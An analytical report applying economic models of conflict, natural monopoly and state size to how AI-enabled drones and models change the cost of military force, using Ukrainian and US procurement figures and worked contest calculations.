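# What economies-of-scale models of force predict when AI makes military power cheap to scale

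## Three families of model and the three outcomes they are asked about

Economies-of-scale models of force explain the number and size of political units partly by the cost of producing military power. Economists built them with cannon, standing armies and border disputes in mind. AI-enabled force (drones that steer themselves, software agents that plan or carry out operations) changes those costs. An army can add a drone or a copy of an agent without training another soldier, but the most advanced systems cost more and more to develop. No published formal model seems to cover the whole question of who gains from this change, so answering it requires combining results from separate literatures and filling the gaps with new calculations.

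Two sorts of cost matter throughout. Fixed cost is what a producer must spend before the first usable unit of force exists, whatever the number built afterwards: research, test ranges, a factory, the training of an AI model. Marginal cost is what one more unit costs once the producer has paid the fixed cost. Total cost divided by the number of units gives average cost. Take an invented drone with a fixed cost of 100 and a marginal cost of 1, in any currency:

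| Units built | Fixed cost | Marginal cost × units | Total cost | Average cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 11 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1.1 |

The marginal cost stays constant, but the average cost falls by nine-tenths because the initial 100 is spread over more drones. Economists call this fall in average cost economies of scale. An actor that needs only ten drones, and has to develop them itself, pays ten times as much per drone as an actor that needs a thousand.

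### Contests: who wins, and how much everyone spends

In economics, a contest is a rivalry in which each party spends resources to improve its chance of taking a prize, as in wars, lawsuits and election campaigns. According to *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006), Trygve Haavelmo was probably the first economist to model the choice between producing things and seizing them, in 1954, and almost nobody followed him until Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman took up the subject decades later. In these models, the parties may arm without fighting, either to deter each other or to bargain from a better position. Economists use the models to work out how much the parties spend on arms as well as who would win.

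At the centre of every contest model stands a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's force into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. The commonest version is the ratio contest:

p₁ = m₁ʳ / (m₁ʳ + m₂ʳ)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the forces of the two sides, and p₁ is the first side's chance of winning. Equal forces give each side a one-half chance of winning, whatever the value of r. Doubling both forces does not change the odds, since only the ratio of the forces matters.

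The exponent r, called the decisiveness of the contest, determines how strongly an advantage in force raises the chance of winning. A side with twice the force of the other wins about 59 per cent of the time when r is 0.5, about 67 per cent when r is 1, 80 per cent when r is 2, and about 97 per cent when r is 5. As r grows without limit, the larger force's chance of winning approaches certainty. Hirshleifer (1989) pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that the Lanchester equations, a standard mathematical description of combat, amount to this extreme case. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report a derivation in which each side's force is multiplied by a random amount, and a higher r means that luck matters less.

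The value of r in a real war is much less clear. In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of any contest success function. Military history offers a rough hint. *The Concept of "Military Economies of Scale"* (1993) describes how firearms brought more than the front ranks into combat, and how an army's capability grows with the square of its size once every soldier can fire on every enemy soldier. If the odds of victory follow the ratio of capabilities, that square law corresponds to an r of 2. This report assumes that link between capability and odds only for illustration, and the square law may not hold for a drone force.

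Decisiveness also affects whether several independent powers can coexist. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer found that anarchy, in which no party rules the others, is sustainable only when the decisiveness parameter is low enough and the parties' incomes stay above the minimum they need to survive.

Under the ratio form, a side with no force loses everything to an opponent with any force at all, so in equilibrium nobody disarms or submits. Hirshleifer therefore proposed the difference form, in which the outcome depends on the absolute gap between the two forces. A lead of ten tanks then counts the same whether the armies have twenty tanks or two thousand. In one of his examples, two rivals value a prize at 400 and 100. The rival with less at stake spends nothing on arms and still keeps about 7 per cent of the prize, because a victor rarely finds and extracts everything. Hirshleifer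 thought the ratio form suited open battlefields with full information and fighting that never slackens, and the difference form suited wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Small polities have often depended on the latter conditions, so the choice of formula affects what the model predicts for them.

### Protection: can two suppliers of force coexist?

A good is a natural monopoly if one producer can supply it more cheaply than any two or more could together. The textbook example in Macmillan's *Economies of Scale and the Regulation of Monopoly* is a subway, since two parallel tunnels cost twice as much to build as one. The invented drone is also a natural monopoly. One producer can build 100 drones for 200, while two producers that build 50 each spend 300 in total, because each pays the fixed cost of 100.

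The economic historian Frederic Lane applied this reasoning to government. *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) summarises his starting point as the idea that governments sell protection, whether or not people want to buy it. Competition usually lowers the price of a good, but among suppliers of violence it tends to raise costs, because each has to arm against the others as well as serve its customers. Natural-monopoly models of protection apply this idea to whether two suppliers of force can last in the same territory or whether one will drive out or absorb the other.

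The answer matters to the people who live there, because a monopolist can charge more than its costs. Tilly illustrates Lane's scheme with a prince who can hold off enemies and keep his subjects in line for 50 million pounds but collects 75 million in taxes. The extra 25 million is what Lane called tribute. Tilly thought the market language was strained because it treats taxpayers as customers who are free to refuse payment and take the consequences. His objection doesn't affect the cost argument, which is about what force costs to produce and doesn't depend on the subjects' consent.

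How much territory one natural monopoly covers depends on the technology of the day. Lane (1958) wrote in a footnote to *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence* that a single province was about the right size in much of medieval Europe, and that anything larger brought disadvantages. By the seventeenth century, a government could hardly keep even one province against outsiders unless its army was strong enough to conquer a national kingdom. For the age of atomic weapons, Lane suggested that perhaps no natural monopoly was smaller than the whole world. Nearly seventy years later, several states hold atomic weapons and none of them governs the rest. A single supplier might well be cheaper, but a rival that already has its own force need not leave the market.

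### Size of states: where borders settle

Size-of-states models take the supply of defence and other public goods as given and use it to explain borders. Spolaore (2009), in *National Borders, Conflict and Peace*, sets out the basic trade-off. A larger population spreads the cost of an army or a court system over more taxpayers, but it also contains more people who want different things from their government. Their loss from sharing one government is called the heterogeneity cost. In the simplest version, a state gains from adding provinces until the saving per head no longer makes up for the extra disagreement. Greater danger from abroad favours larger states because it makes shared defence more valuable, while peace makes it easier for regions to become independent.

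The families of model overlap. Spolaore's model of borders includes a ratio contest with r equal to 1, so a population with twice its neighbour's weapons controls two-thirds of the land between them. The border can move without a fight, because each side gets what it could expect to win in one.

Economists linked the size of states to the cost of weapons by studying early modern Europe. Bean (1973), in *War and the Birth of the Nation State*, argued that fifteenth-century cannon made small medieval forts vulnerable, which gave the advantage to large standing armies and the centralised governments that could pay for them. Friedman (1977), in *A Theory of the Size and Shape of Nations*, focused on revenue instead, arguing that territory goes to whichever ruler can collect the most from it, so taxes on trade favour large nations and taxes on land rent favour small ones.

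Gennaioli and Voth (2012), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, count hundreds of European statelets and principalities in 1500 and only a handful of powerful centralised states by 1800. They attribute the change to the rising cost of war, together with how divided each country was at the outset. Bean's explanation based on cannon has held up less well. Tilly objected that sieges with infantry and artillery became normal only in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and that new fortifications soon cancelled much of the cannon's advantage. Naval warfare was also becoming more decisive in this period, and it may have favoured small maritime powers such as the Dutch Republic. Tilly did concede that the new fortifications were expensive, which helped states with a larger tax base. A weapon can evidently change the size of states through the cost of defending against it, even after it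 stops winning sieges.

Modern budgets give the idea only limited support. Friedman, reviewing Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore's book *The Size of Nations* for the Independent Institute, noted that their data show no statistically significant saving per head on defence in larger countries, though they do show a saving on schooling, where one would hardly expect it. He added that spending is a poor test because a country that can buy security more cheaply may choose to buy more of it. Economies of scale in making a weapon are easy to demonstrate on paper, but whether they reduce a whole country's defence bill is still an open empirical question.

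### What would count as each outcome

Three outcomes are in dispute, and they are easily confused. "One dominant actor" means that a single state or coalition could defeat all the others, even if they combined, with losses it would accept. The United States could outspend every rival on its military and still not be dominant in this sense if a war against them would bring greater losses than it would accept.

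"Stronger incumbents" means that actors who already hold power become harder to displace. Abroad, the incumbents are the leading states. At home, the incumbent is the sitting government, which may face a coup, a revolt or a breakaway province. There can be several incumbents at once and their number need not change, so the right measure is turnover, meaning how often challengers succeed. Dominance can even increase while incumbents lose, as it would if a newcomer overtook today's great powers and came to dominate them.

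"More viable small polities" means that more small political units can afford to deter or defeat attempts to absorb them, whatever their rank among the powers. The test is whether the minimum size a unit needs to protect itself is falling.

Leading states can pull ahead while small ones become harder to conquer. Suppose the strongest state has one and a half times the force of the runner-up. It also has a small neighbour whose territory is worth 50 to it and would cost 30 to conquer, so conquest is worthwhile. Some years later, it has three times the runner-up's force, but the neighbour has bought thousands of cheap drones, and conquest would now cost 70. The strongest state would still win the war, but it is deterred in the ordinary way, because conquest would cost more than the territory is worth. A contest success function gives the chance of victory, but a small polity's viability also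 depends on the cost of victory to the attacker.

That combination lasts only while the leading state's best systems cannot easily defeat the cheap drones. If they can, the neighbour is as vulnerable as it was before it had them. Full dominance is even harder to reconcile with viable small polities, because a polity is not protecting itself if the dominant actor could easily take it and has merely chosen not to. The outcomes can also conflict within a country, since a province that arms itself and secedes adds a small polity but defeats the incumbent government it leaves.

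In the cost pattern under test, marginal cost falls while the fixed cost of frontier systems rises. A frontier system is one of the most capable AI models or weapons systems available at a given date. The two changes have opposite effects on average cost whatever the real prices turn out to be, as the invented drone shows. Suppose a new generation cuts its marginal cost from 1 to 0.1 and raises its fixed cost from 100 to 1,000. An actor that develops the drone and builds 100 of them now pays an average of 10.1 for each, up from 2. At 1,000 units, both generations average 1.1 each. At 10,000 units, the average drops from 1.01 to 0.2. The new generation therefore raises average cost for small producers and lowers it for very large ones, which looks bad for small polities.

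But a small polity may not have to develop anything. It might copy a design, buy from a supplier that has already recovered its costs, or run an open-weight model, which is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters so that others can run and adapt it. Its cost per unit could then come close to 0.1, and it would gain more from the new generation than from the old. So a great deal depends on who has to pay the fixed cost, and on how far a frontier system can beat the cheaper ones that everybody else can get.

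## What AI-enabled force costs to develop and to multiply

The invented drone had one fixed cost and one marginal cost. A real AI-guided drone depends on several layers that different people develop and pay for: an airframe with a warhead, onboard guidance software, sensors and radio links for finding the target, and the factories and parts suppliers that make them. An army may also use a frontier AI model to sort intelligence or plan strikes. Each layer has its own costs. Both the fixed and the marginal cost look low for the small attack drone, which has changed the war in Ukraine more than any other layer.

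Most published figures are prices. A price normally covers the marginal cost, a share of the fixed cost and some profit, so it is an upper limit on the marginal cost unless the maker sells at a loss.

### Small attack drones

Most of the drones that Ukraine and Russia build are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies into the target while watching video from the drone's camera. In January 2026 Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council said the country had more than 160 companies making FPV drones, with a combined capacity of more than 8 million a year, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026) gives a somewhat lower figure of 6 to 7 million for actual output in 2026. By October the defence ministry's FPV contracts were already 54 per cent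 above the total for all of 2025, which the ministry attributed partly to foreign partners' support, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Міноборони* (2026) reported.

The ministry planned to order 4.5 million FPV drones and spend more than 110 billion hryvnias on drones, according to Новини.LIVE's *110 миллиардов на дроны*. If all that money went on FPV drones, each would cost about 24,000 hryvnias, or $580 at an assumed 42 hryvnias to the dollar. Some of the money presumably buys other types of drone, so the true figure may be lower. Davis (2025) calculates in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs more than 130 times as much as an FPV drone.

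Competition has helped to bring prices down. Eight makers bid for FPV drone contracts in a 2025 tender, and Ukraine's defence ministry paid 1.55 billion hryvnias, about a quarter less than the 2.06 billion it had expected, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Міноборони зекономила майже 511 млн грн завдяки новій процедурі закупівлі FPV-дронів*.

The number of makers suggests that spreading a fixed cost over more drones doesn't save a lot of money. A capacity of 8 million drones a year across 160 companies is an average of 50,000 each. Davis mentions a single Ukrainian firm that makes more than 30,000 a month, over seven times that average. If size gave such firms a large cost advantage, they should be driving the small ones out. They haven't, although a wartime government short of drones may be keeping some inefficient makers in business.

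The United States has published target prices for increasing order sizes, which allow a closer estimate. In December 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, planned to buy about 340,000 small attack drones over two years for $1 billion. Under the schedule in Lopez (2025), *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, twelve vendors would first build 30,000 drones at $5,000 each. In the fourth and final round, five vendors would build 150,000 at $2,300 each.

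Suppose that the vendors in a round share the order equally, that each pays the same fixed cost F in every round, and that the price just covers average cost. Each vendor then builds 2,500 drones in the first round and 30,000 in the last. With c for marginal cost:

5,000 = c + F/2,500

2,300 = c + F/30,000

These equations give a fixed cost of about $7.4 million per vendor and a marginal cost of about $2,050. Both estimates depend on the equations' assumptions and on target prices. If the planners also expected components to get cheaper between rounds, the implied fixed cost is lower.

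On these numbers the small drone is a natural monopoly in the strict sense, because one vendor could build all 150,000 for about $2,100 each, while five vendors would need $200 more per drone. According to Brest (2026), in *The US Military’s $1 Billion Drone Plan to Take on China*, the officials in charge want to end up with two to four makers, since relying on one would put the supply at risk. They evidently don't think a saving of less than a tenth justifies that risk.

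The price the United States pays per drone has not fallen so far. Brest puts the first order at 30,000 drones for about $150 million and the second at 60,000 for $300 million, or about $5,000 each in both cases. However, the second order includes longer-range drones, for which Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* gives a projected price of $5,500, against $4,500 for the close-quarters type. It also excluded Chinese motors and battery packs. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reported that officials described the newer drones as cheaper and more capable, but the order totals don't show a lower price.

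The planned price has also risen, and a large fall in the American price is still a forecast. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Order for 60K More Drones as Drone Dominance Competition Expands* gave the price target in June 2026 as about $3,000, up from $2,300. Brest's figures for the whole programme are now $1.1 billion and roughly 300,000 drones, so the 210,000 or so still to come would have to average about $3,100.

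### Larger drones and advanced weapons

The Iranian Shahed is a slow, propeller-driven drone that flies a long way and explodes on its target. In a personal blog post, *Imagining the Drone Air Force*, Vernon (2025) estimates that such drones can cost as little as $50,000, against $1 million or more for a cruise missile. The drones are easy to shoot down and carry a small payload, so they aren't equal substitutes for cruise missiles.

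The American copy of the Shahed is more informative about fixed cost. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) reports that SpektreWorks, a company with possibly as few as fifteen employees, reverse-engineered the Iranian design and had its LUCAS drone flying in combat less than a year after winning a $30 million contract. Iran had already paid to find out what worked. Here the richest military in the world copied a sanctioned middle power, so the follower who saves the fixed cost need not be small. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) counts more than 1,300 one-way attack drones among the year's deliveries to the US command for the Middle East. The package cost about $782 million, but most of it consisted of counter-drone systems, so the price of an attack drone can't be calculated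 from the total.

Interceptor drones, which ram other drones or explode beside them, have also become cheap. Vernon puts them at no more than a few thousand dollars. In May 2026 Livingstone (2026), in *NATO nations size up an interceptor-drone bazaar where low price is everything*, described makers who now compete over differences of thousands of dollars, where they once competed over millions. (What this does to the balance between attack and defence depends on how many drones each interceptor stops.)

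Advanced weapons still have high fixed costs. Steckler gives the example of the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter for which the US Navy awarded a $262 million development contract in 2012. The Navy cleared it for operations in 2019 and decided to give it up in 2024. The THAAD missile defence system took sixteen years from contract to first fielding. Testing alone accounts for 21 per cent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 per cent for guided weapons, according to RAND figures that Steckler cites. The units are also expensive. Vernon puts the drones that the US Air Force wants to fly beside its stealth fighters at $10 million to $30 million each.

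Ukraine has cut its testing and approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, because a bad drone costs little to throw away. A soldier told Steckler that if a system goes wrong, his unit stops using it. A low marginal cost can therefore lower the fixed cost, because the army does part of the testing in use, with drones it can afford to lose. For small drones, the two costs seem to have fallen together, whereas the premise under test has them moving in opposite directions.

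### Guidance software

An FPV drone often loses its radio link near the target, where jamming is strongest. With a guidance module, the pilot marks the target on screen and software flies the last part of the route. Steckler reports that the module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian start-up, costs $300 per drone, while the carnegieaisafety blog's *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* gives a range of $150 to $620.

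A March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which Steckler cites, found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from roughly 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. For illustration, a $600 drone that reaches its target 15 per cent of the time costs $4,000 per arrival. If a $300 module raises the success rate to 75 per cent, the drone costs $900, or 50 per cent more, but each arrival costs $1,200, or 70 per cent less. Unit prices can therefore fall much less than the cost of force, or even rise while it falls. This calculation overstates the software's benefit because it counts drones that reach a target, not targets destroyed, and Steckler notes that the strikes remain imprecise. It also leaves out the cost of the pilot each drone still needs.

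Writing the software and collecting the video to train it is a fixed cost, but it can't be very high if start-ups can recover it at $300 a module. The task is narrow, and the start-ups build on expensive work that others did in chips and computer vision. A small airframe limits more ambitious autonomy. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models perform roughly 30 per cent worse on the small processors that drones carry than in the laboratory. Davis calculates that a drone could lift an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, but that its battery would run the chip for only about ten seconds. Drones this cheap can't run a frontier model on board, so an army that wants one to direct them has to run it elsewhere and keep a communications link open.

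### Frontier AI models and who pays for them

A trained AI model is a file, so making another copy costs almost nothing. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, takes up about 700 gigabytes and would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail, as Davis points out.

But running a copy takes chips and electricity, so the marginal cost of a software agent is more like a wage than a purchase price, since it grows with every hour the agent works. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent costs $2 an hour to run. A thousand of them working around the clock for a year would cost about $17.5 million. Vision of Humanity, the website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that leading Chinese open-weight models are up to 50 times cheaper to run than their American counterparts. If a model at the top of that range could do the same work, the bill would fall to about $350,000. The comparison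 is between suppliers, so it doesn't show how fast the price of a given level of ability falls over time.

The fixed cost of a model depends heavily on whether its developer leads or follows. According to Davis, DeepSeek-V3 cost a tenth as much to train as the best models American firms released the year before. Vision of Humanity, summarising Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese frontier models has essentially closed, although China's private investment in AI is less than 5 per cent of America's. That figure excludes Chinese state spending, and open-weight models still tend to trail the best closed ones. Even so, getting close to the frontier seems to cost far less than reaching it first. Because these figures compare developers with each other, they are better evidence that fixed costs are high than that they are rising.

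Armies also benefit from development that they did not pay for. In the United States, private investors and customers fund much of the work on frontier models. Steckler, for example, cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that computer vision had raised the pace of the Pentagon's Maven targeting system from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, a commercial language model from Anthropic, raised it to 5,000. The state still has to pay to fit such models into its own systems, and Vision of Humanity puts the value of the Pentagon's Maven contracts with the software company Palantir at about $1.3 billion by May 2025.

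Adding all commercial AI spending to the cost of military power would therefore overstate both what a state has to spend and what it controls. Steckler recounts that Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over the use of AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If a company pays the fixed cost of developing AI, a government may have to bargain with that company over how to use it.

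### Sensing and communications

Davis calculates that a satellite navigation receiver now costs 0.13 per cent of what it did in 1980. In today's dollars, the US Army's portable receiver of that time cost as much as a median house in Mississippi, while a modern chip costs about as much as a toaster. But the chip is useful only because the United States keeps the GPS satellites in orbit and lets anybody receive their signals. Users pay the marginal cost of a receiver, while the US government pays the fixed cost of the satellites. Satellite internet services such as Starlink, which some Ukrainian bomber drones use to avoid jamming, divide the costs similarly, but users also pay a private owner for access.

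Camera drones cost more than the FPV drones they support. Ekonomichna Pravda's *Агентство Міноборони замовило дронів на 2,5 мільярда* (2026) lists a Ukrainian state order for 5,800 sets of the Matrice 4T, a Chinese commercial drone with a thermal camera, at 192,485 to 202,822 hryvnias a set. That is about eight times the estimated price of an FPV drone, but the Matrice can return and fly again. Ukraine paid towards its development only through the purchase price.

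The carnegieaisafety post argues that this layer will return military power to the United States and China. If future drones carry language models that plan their own missions, they will be only as good as the data they receive, and only those two countries have the satellites, aircraft and intelligence agencies to supply it at scale. In 2024 Maven drew on 179 live feeds.

The fixed cost is real, but the argument depends on the assumption that owning sensors means having usable data. Steckler quotes a US Army project manager who said in 2024 that the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled, and the chief technology officer of a navy AI task force, who said the fleet captured only a tiny percentage of the data its ships produced. Davis describes how cheap sensors and open-source investigators are making once-expensive intelligence more widely available. A few thousand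 commercial cameras may be enough for a small polity defending a known border, but the superpowers' advantage looks much more secure in finding mobile targets a thousand kilometres away.

### Factories and components

A quadcopter needs four motors, so making 6 million quadcopters a year takes 24 million motors. These motors need permanent magnets, and Vision of Humanity puts China's share of production at 90 to 98 per cent. It also counts more than 80,000 parts, spread across about 1,900 American weapons systems, that require minerals under Chinese control. Steckler adds that the United States relies on China for batteries, and that China is on course to control the market for the older, simpler chips that drones use for flight control and radio. The United States and its allies lead in the advanced chips that run the guidance software, but Russia also gets these chips through grey-market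 dealers.

Losing an input can stop drone production even if that input is a tiny part of the drone's cost. Suppose the magnets in a $580 drone cost $5. If their price rises tenfold, the drone costs $625, which hardly matters. But if the supplier stops selling, the manufacturer can't make the drone at any price until someone else builds a magnet plant. The fixed cost of producing the finished drone may be a few million dollars, but that figure excludes the mines, refineries and component factories that others have already paid for.

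American purchases show what it costs to do without Chinese parts. Steckler quotes one manufacturer's claim that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", and attributes this to the rules on Chinese components. The gap is much smaller for finished drones. The Pentagon's $5,000 is eight to nine times the estimated Ukrainian price, though the drones differ in specification. Labour accounts for some of the difference, because Ukrainian factory workers earn roughly a tenth of American wages. The hundredfold figure might hold for particular parts. Money hasn't solved the problem quickly, either. Roblin (2026) reports in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that component shortages slowed deliveries from the first American order.

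The Department of War (2026) uses an advance market commitment to get American factories built. It announces quantities and prices beforehand and promises to buy from vendors whose drones pass its tests. The vendors pay the fixed cost, and the government reduces the risk that nobody will buy. A small state can make a similar promise, but its smaller order gives a vendor fewer drones over which to spread that cost.

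Ukraine claims to have moved component production home, but Steckler finds that it still depends on Chinese parts. Its fibre-optic drones, which trail a thin glass cable that nobody can jam, are also exposed to the world price of optical fibre, and the ministry now adjusts contract prices when that price rises, according to Delo.ua's *Закупівлі дронів для армії зросли вдвічі* (2026). Military factories also compete with the AI industry for parts. A builder of unmanned ships told Steckler that shipbuilders want the same Caterpillar engines that data-centre developers use in generators. Commercial AI spending therefore makes some military hardware harder to get, even as it gives the military better software for free.

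### Which layers are cheap to copy and expensive to originate

The table's dollar figures for Ukrainian drones assume an exchange rate of 42 hryvnias to the dollar. The $7 million figure is calculated from the American target prices.

| Layer | Fixed cost | Marginal cost or price | Cheap to copy, expensive to originate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | About $7 million per maker; more than 160 makers in Ukraine | About $580 in Ukraine, $5,000 in the US | No, cheap in both respects |
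| Shahed-type drone | $30 million contract for the American copy | From about $50,000 | Partly, since copying saves much of the development |
| Advanced aircraft and missile defence | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and often a decade of testing | $10–30 million for a US escort drone | No, expensive in both respects |
| Onboard guidance | Low enough for start-ups | $150–620 a module | Only mildly |
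| Frontier AI model | High for the leader, perhaps a tenth of that for a close follower | Almost nothing to copy, but chips and power to run | Yes |
| Sensing and communications | High for satellites, low for a buyer of commercial drones | A toaster's price for a GPS chip, about $4,700 for a camera drone | Yes for satellite services |
| Components | High for magnets and chips | Low while the supplier keeps selling | Yes, but the maker can refuse to sell |

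The pattern fits AI models and satellite services best and small attack drones worst, although people usually mean such drones when they say that AI has made force cheap. An economic model with a single fixed cost for "force" would therefore misjudge a small polity's position. It would either overstate how hard it is for the polity to start producing cheap drones or hide the layers that the polity could never build alone.

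Almost any government and many armed groups can afford an entry cost of $7 million. But they have to get what they can't build from suppliers who may stop providing it. China can hold back magnets, the United States can deny its satellite signals to a region, and an AI company can refuse a customer. Open-weight models are the exception, because a developer can't take back a file that others have already downloaded, but whoever runs the model still needs chips.

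## What happens to a contest when every unit of force gets cheaper

Almost anyone can buy Chinese motors and satellite navigation chips or download an open-weight model, so when their cost falls, it usually falls for both sides of a conflict. In the most common contest model, this favours neither the strong side, which can now build enormous swarms, nor the weak side, which can now afford an air force. Both sides build more weapons, spend the same amount as before and face the same odds.

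### A price cut that both sides share

Suppose each side's force m is its spending x divided by the unit cost c. Put x/c into the ratio contest in place of m:

p₁ = (x₁/c)ʳ / ((x₁/c)ʳ + (x₂/c)ʳ) = x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ)

Every term contains the same 1/cʳ, so the unit cost cancels and the odds depend only on what the two sides spend.

In this model, cheaper weapons also don't change how much two equal rivals spend. If the prize is worth V to each side, each chooses its spending to maximize its expected winnings minus that spending. It spends until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which for the first side means r·p₁·p₂·V/x₁ = 1. Equal rivals each win half the time, so each spends rV/4, which doesn't depend on the unit cost.

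The published models contain all the pieces of this result. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, points out that a shared unit cost drops out if one measures effort in money, and finds that each side spends a quarter of the prize's value, V, when r is 1. Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive spending of rV/4 per side for values of r up to 1. The payoffs in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) imply the same formula up to r = 2, where the two rivals together spend the full value of the prize.

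For example, if the prize is worth $400 million and r is 1, each side spends $100 million, which buys 20,000 drones at $5,000 each. If the price drops to $500, each side buys 200,000 drones, still for $100 million, and still wins half the time.

When r is above 2, the ratio contest has no equilibrium in fixed budgets, so whatever the rivals spend, at least one would want to change its budget on its own. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) proves this, using economists' other name for the ratio contest. The rivals have to vary their spending unpredictably, and on average they gain nothing from the contest. But a dollar of spending still has the same effect on the odds at any shared price, so the price still cancels out.

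An equal price cut for both sides also leaves the odds unchanged when one side is poor. In the lecture notes, a nation whose budget is less than a quarter of the prize's value may have to spend everything it has. If the prize is worth 400 and the poor nation has 25, its richer rival does best to spend 75, and the poor nation wins a quarter of the time. After a tenfold price cut, the poor nation can field ten times as many drones, but its rival fields ten times as many too, so the poor nation still wins a quarter of the time.

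Cheaper force also doesn't necessarily free up money for civilian use. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also analyse a model in which each side divides its resources between weapons and production, and the winner takes everything both sides produce. Equal rivals devote a share r/(r + 1) of their resources to weapons, or half when r is 1. Substituting x/c into that model leaves the share unchanged. All these calculations ignore the fixed cost of entering the contest and assume that everything a side needs to fight gets cheaper together.

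### When one side pays less

Unit costs no longer cancel if the two sides pay different prices. The ratio p₁/p₂ becomes (x₁/x₂ × c₂/c₁)ʳ, so paying half the rival's unit cost has the same effect as having twice the rival's budget. The table gives the favoured side's chance of winning.

| Favoured side's advantage | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 60 against 50, same unit cost | 55% | 59% | 67% |
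| Equal budgets, half the rival's unit cost | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| Equal budgets, a ninth of the rival's unit cost | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The lecture notes show that when r is 1, both sides spend the same amount even if one has more effective weapons. If one side's weapons are twice as effective, each side spends two-ninths of the prize, slightly less than the quarter that each spends when they are equally matched.

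A more decisive contest discourages the weaker side from taking part. At r = 2 and a twofold cost advantage, the same rule for choosing a budget would have each side spend 32 per cent of the prize. The high-cost side can expect to win only 20 per cent of the prize, so it would do better to stay out. But if it reliably stayed out, the other side could cut its own spending to almost nothing, and arming would be worthwhile again. According to *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021), earlier work on ratio contests found equilibria in which the stronger side arms steadily and the weaker one switches unpredictably between doing nothing and attacking.

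The richest state can pay more per weapon than a poorer one. The Pentagon pays eight to nine times the estimated Ukrainian price for a small attack drone, so if the drones were equally good, the American side would need eight to nine times the budget to have even odds. Economies of scale have the opposite effect, because they favour the large buyer.

A cost advantage lasts only until the rival copies it. Davis reports that both armies in Ukraine have adapted to each other's innovations in electronic warfare, often in less than twelve weeks. He compares this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run as hard as she can to stay in place. In the ratio contest, a side that halves its unit cost raises its chance of winning from 50 to 67 per cent, but that chance falls back to 50 when its rival catches up.

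### When the gap in numbers decides

In a difference contest, even a shared price cut changes the odds. The usual formula is:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(m₂ − m₁)))

The parameter k measures how much each extra unit of lead matters. Each side's force is its budget divided by the unit cost, m = x/c, so the exponent becomes k(x₂ − x₁)/c, and halving the unit cost has the same effect as doubling k. With budgets of 60 and 50, k = 0.1 and a unit cost of 1, the stronger side leads by ten units and wins 73 per cent of the time. If the unit cost falls to 0.1, it leads by a hundred units and wins more than 99.9 per cent of the time. In the ratio contest at r = 1, it wins 55 per cent of the time at either unit cost.

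This prediction of dominance depends on the weaker side keeping its budget at 50. If both sides choose their budgets, cheaper force makes fighting more attractive to each of them. When neither side is armed, the first unit of force raises its owner's chance of winning by about k/4. That gain is worth kV/4, so arming is worthwhile if kV/4 exceeds the unit cost. Hirshleifer found that, at a unit cost of 1, two equal rivals can both stay disarmed if the prize is worth no more than 4/k. For a unit cost of c, the limit is 4c/k. With k = 0.04 and a prize of 100, peace just holds at a unit cost of 1, with each side keeping 50, and any price cut that both sides receive ends it.

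Ewerhart proves a more general version, in which the contest always has exactly one equilibrium, which is either peace, submission by one side, insurgency, or war. Lowering costs for both sides can turn peace into war. Lowering them for the weaker side alone can turn submission into insurgency and then into war. Ewerhart suggests the fur trade as a possible example, since it made firearms affordable for Native Americans from the early seventeenth century. He lists armed drones among the advances that could have such effects, and he found it much harder to think of a conflict that ended peacefully because weapons improved.

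A price cut can lead a rival that had submitted to fight, even when both sides get the same cut. In Hirshleifer's example, two rivals value the prize at 400 and 100, and at the original price the second spends nothing. If the unit cost halves for both, the first would do best against an unarmed opponent by buying 85 units for about 43. But the second could then buy 129 units for about 65 and win 85 per cent of the time, for an expected gain of about 21. Staying unarmed would bring it only 3, so it now has a reason to fight.

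Ewerhart also calculates what happens as randomness disappears from the contest, which has the same effect on the formula as a unit cost that falls towards zero. The contest becomes an auction in which both bidders pay their bids, whoever wins. The rival with 400 at stake can expect to gain 300 and the other rival nothing. In the standard solution, the weaker rival stays out three-quarters of the time but still wins one time in eight. So even when weapons cost almost nothing, the stronger side's chance of winning is 87.5 per cent, well short of the 99.9 per cent suggested by the fixed-budget case. The two equal rivals who kept 50 each in peace can now expect to gain nothing, because they spend the whole value of the prize on fighting over it.

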